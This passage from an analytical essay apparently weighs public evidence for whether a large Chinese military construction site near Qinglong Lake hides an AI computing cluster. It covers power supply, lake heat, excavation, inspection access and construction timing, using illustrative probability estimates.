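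The reported secrecy is only weak evidence of hidden AI computing. Signs at the site forbid photography, guards turn visitors away, and Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* mentions closed hiking trails. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the site has a 0.5% chance of hiding AI computing before the analyst considers these three measures, and that each measure is three times as likely at a hidden AI site as at any other site. One decision to keep the site secret would produce all three, so the analyst should apply the ratio only once, which gives 1.5%, rather than three times, which gives 12%. Even 1.5% is too high, since a nuclear command bunker would have the same guards.

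The news coverage also has a common source. Taiwan News, Global Construction Review and Straight Arrow News all relay the Financial Times article, so they count as one report.

### What would change the estimate

The table applies the earlier steps to a possible AI cluster of 100 MW or more at the site.

| Step | Would raise the probability | Would lower it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | A supply at least 100 MW larger than the offices and bunkers need | A supply too small for 100 MW | Overhead lines and open substations, yes; buried cables and meter readings, no |
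| Heat | A lake warmer than its neighbours in winter, or far too many cooling towers | A normal lake and modest cooling equipment after the complex opens | Yes, from free and commercial satellite images |
| Excavation | Large water pipes or unusually big ventilation openings | Shelters with neither | Partly, in images from before the roofs went on |
| Access | Testimony from staff or suppliers, or racks that an inspector sees | A thorough visit to halls the inspectors choose | Refusals, yes; the interior, no |
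| Timing | Transformers and racks arriving after the roofs, then steady heat | Years of operation without a large constant load | Construction dates, yes; deliveries, rarely |

Power is a weaker clue here than at an empty tunnel, because the buildings could draw a lot of power without any AI cluster. The Pentagon has about 600,000 m² of floor space. If the Chinese complex had ten times that and used an assumed 25 watts per square metre, it would draw 150 MW. Comparisons with the Pentagon may refer to land area rather than floor space, in which case the demand could be far lower. An analyst would have to measure the finished buildings before deciding that the power supply was larger than they needed.

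A meter on the supply line would help much more, but only China would have the readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a passive meter outside the chips can detect the rhythm of a training run hidden among ordinary AI work. The method held up against many attempts to disguise the run, and only varying the real work in each step made it less effective.

Qinglong Lake offers a better public test. Offices need little cooling in January, so a steady flow of heat into the lake in midwinter would be hard to attribute to them. By the earlier estimate, 100 MW would warm a 1 km² lake enough for Landsat to detect. Webster has in mind campuses with hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips. A million H100s would draw 1.3 to 1.5 GW and give off far more heat than a lake that small could take, so a cluster on that scale would need cooling towers or a large supply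 of river water.

Power and heat are not fully independent evidence either, because the heat comes from the electricity. A warm lake would confirm that the site was really using the power, but only the timing of the warming would help to distinguish a data center from an office block.

As at Behjatabad, the excavation alone is poor evidence. The most useful photographs would show pipe trenches or ventilation shafts while they were still open. Such photographs already exist if a satellite passed over at the right time.

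No agreement gives foreigners a right to enter the site, and China would refuse access to a command bunker whether or not it held AI chips. Even under managed access, inspectors who visited early might find unfinished rooms that could later hold almost anything, as happened at Kumchang-ri. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest programmes that reward whistleblowers, who could describe what the owners plan to install.

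Timing also explains why a cold lake means little so far. Crews were putting on roofs in April 2026. If fitting out began then and takes 12 to 27 months, the range from xAI and Gothenburg, a cluster would start between April 2027 and July 2028. An analyst could therefore learn little from the lake's temperature until the winter of 2027–28, or a year later if the work goes slowly.
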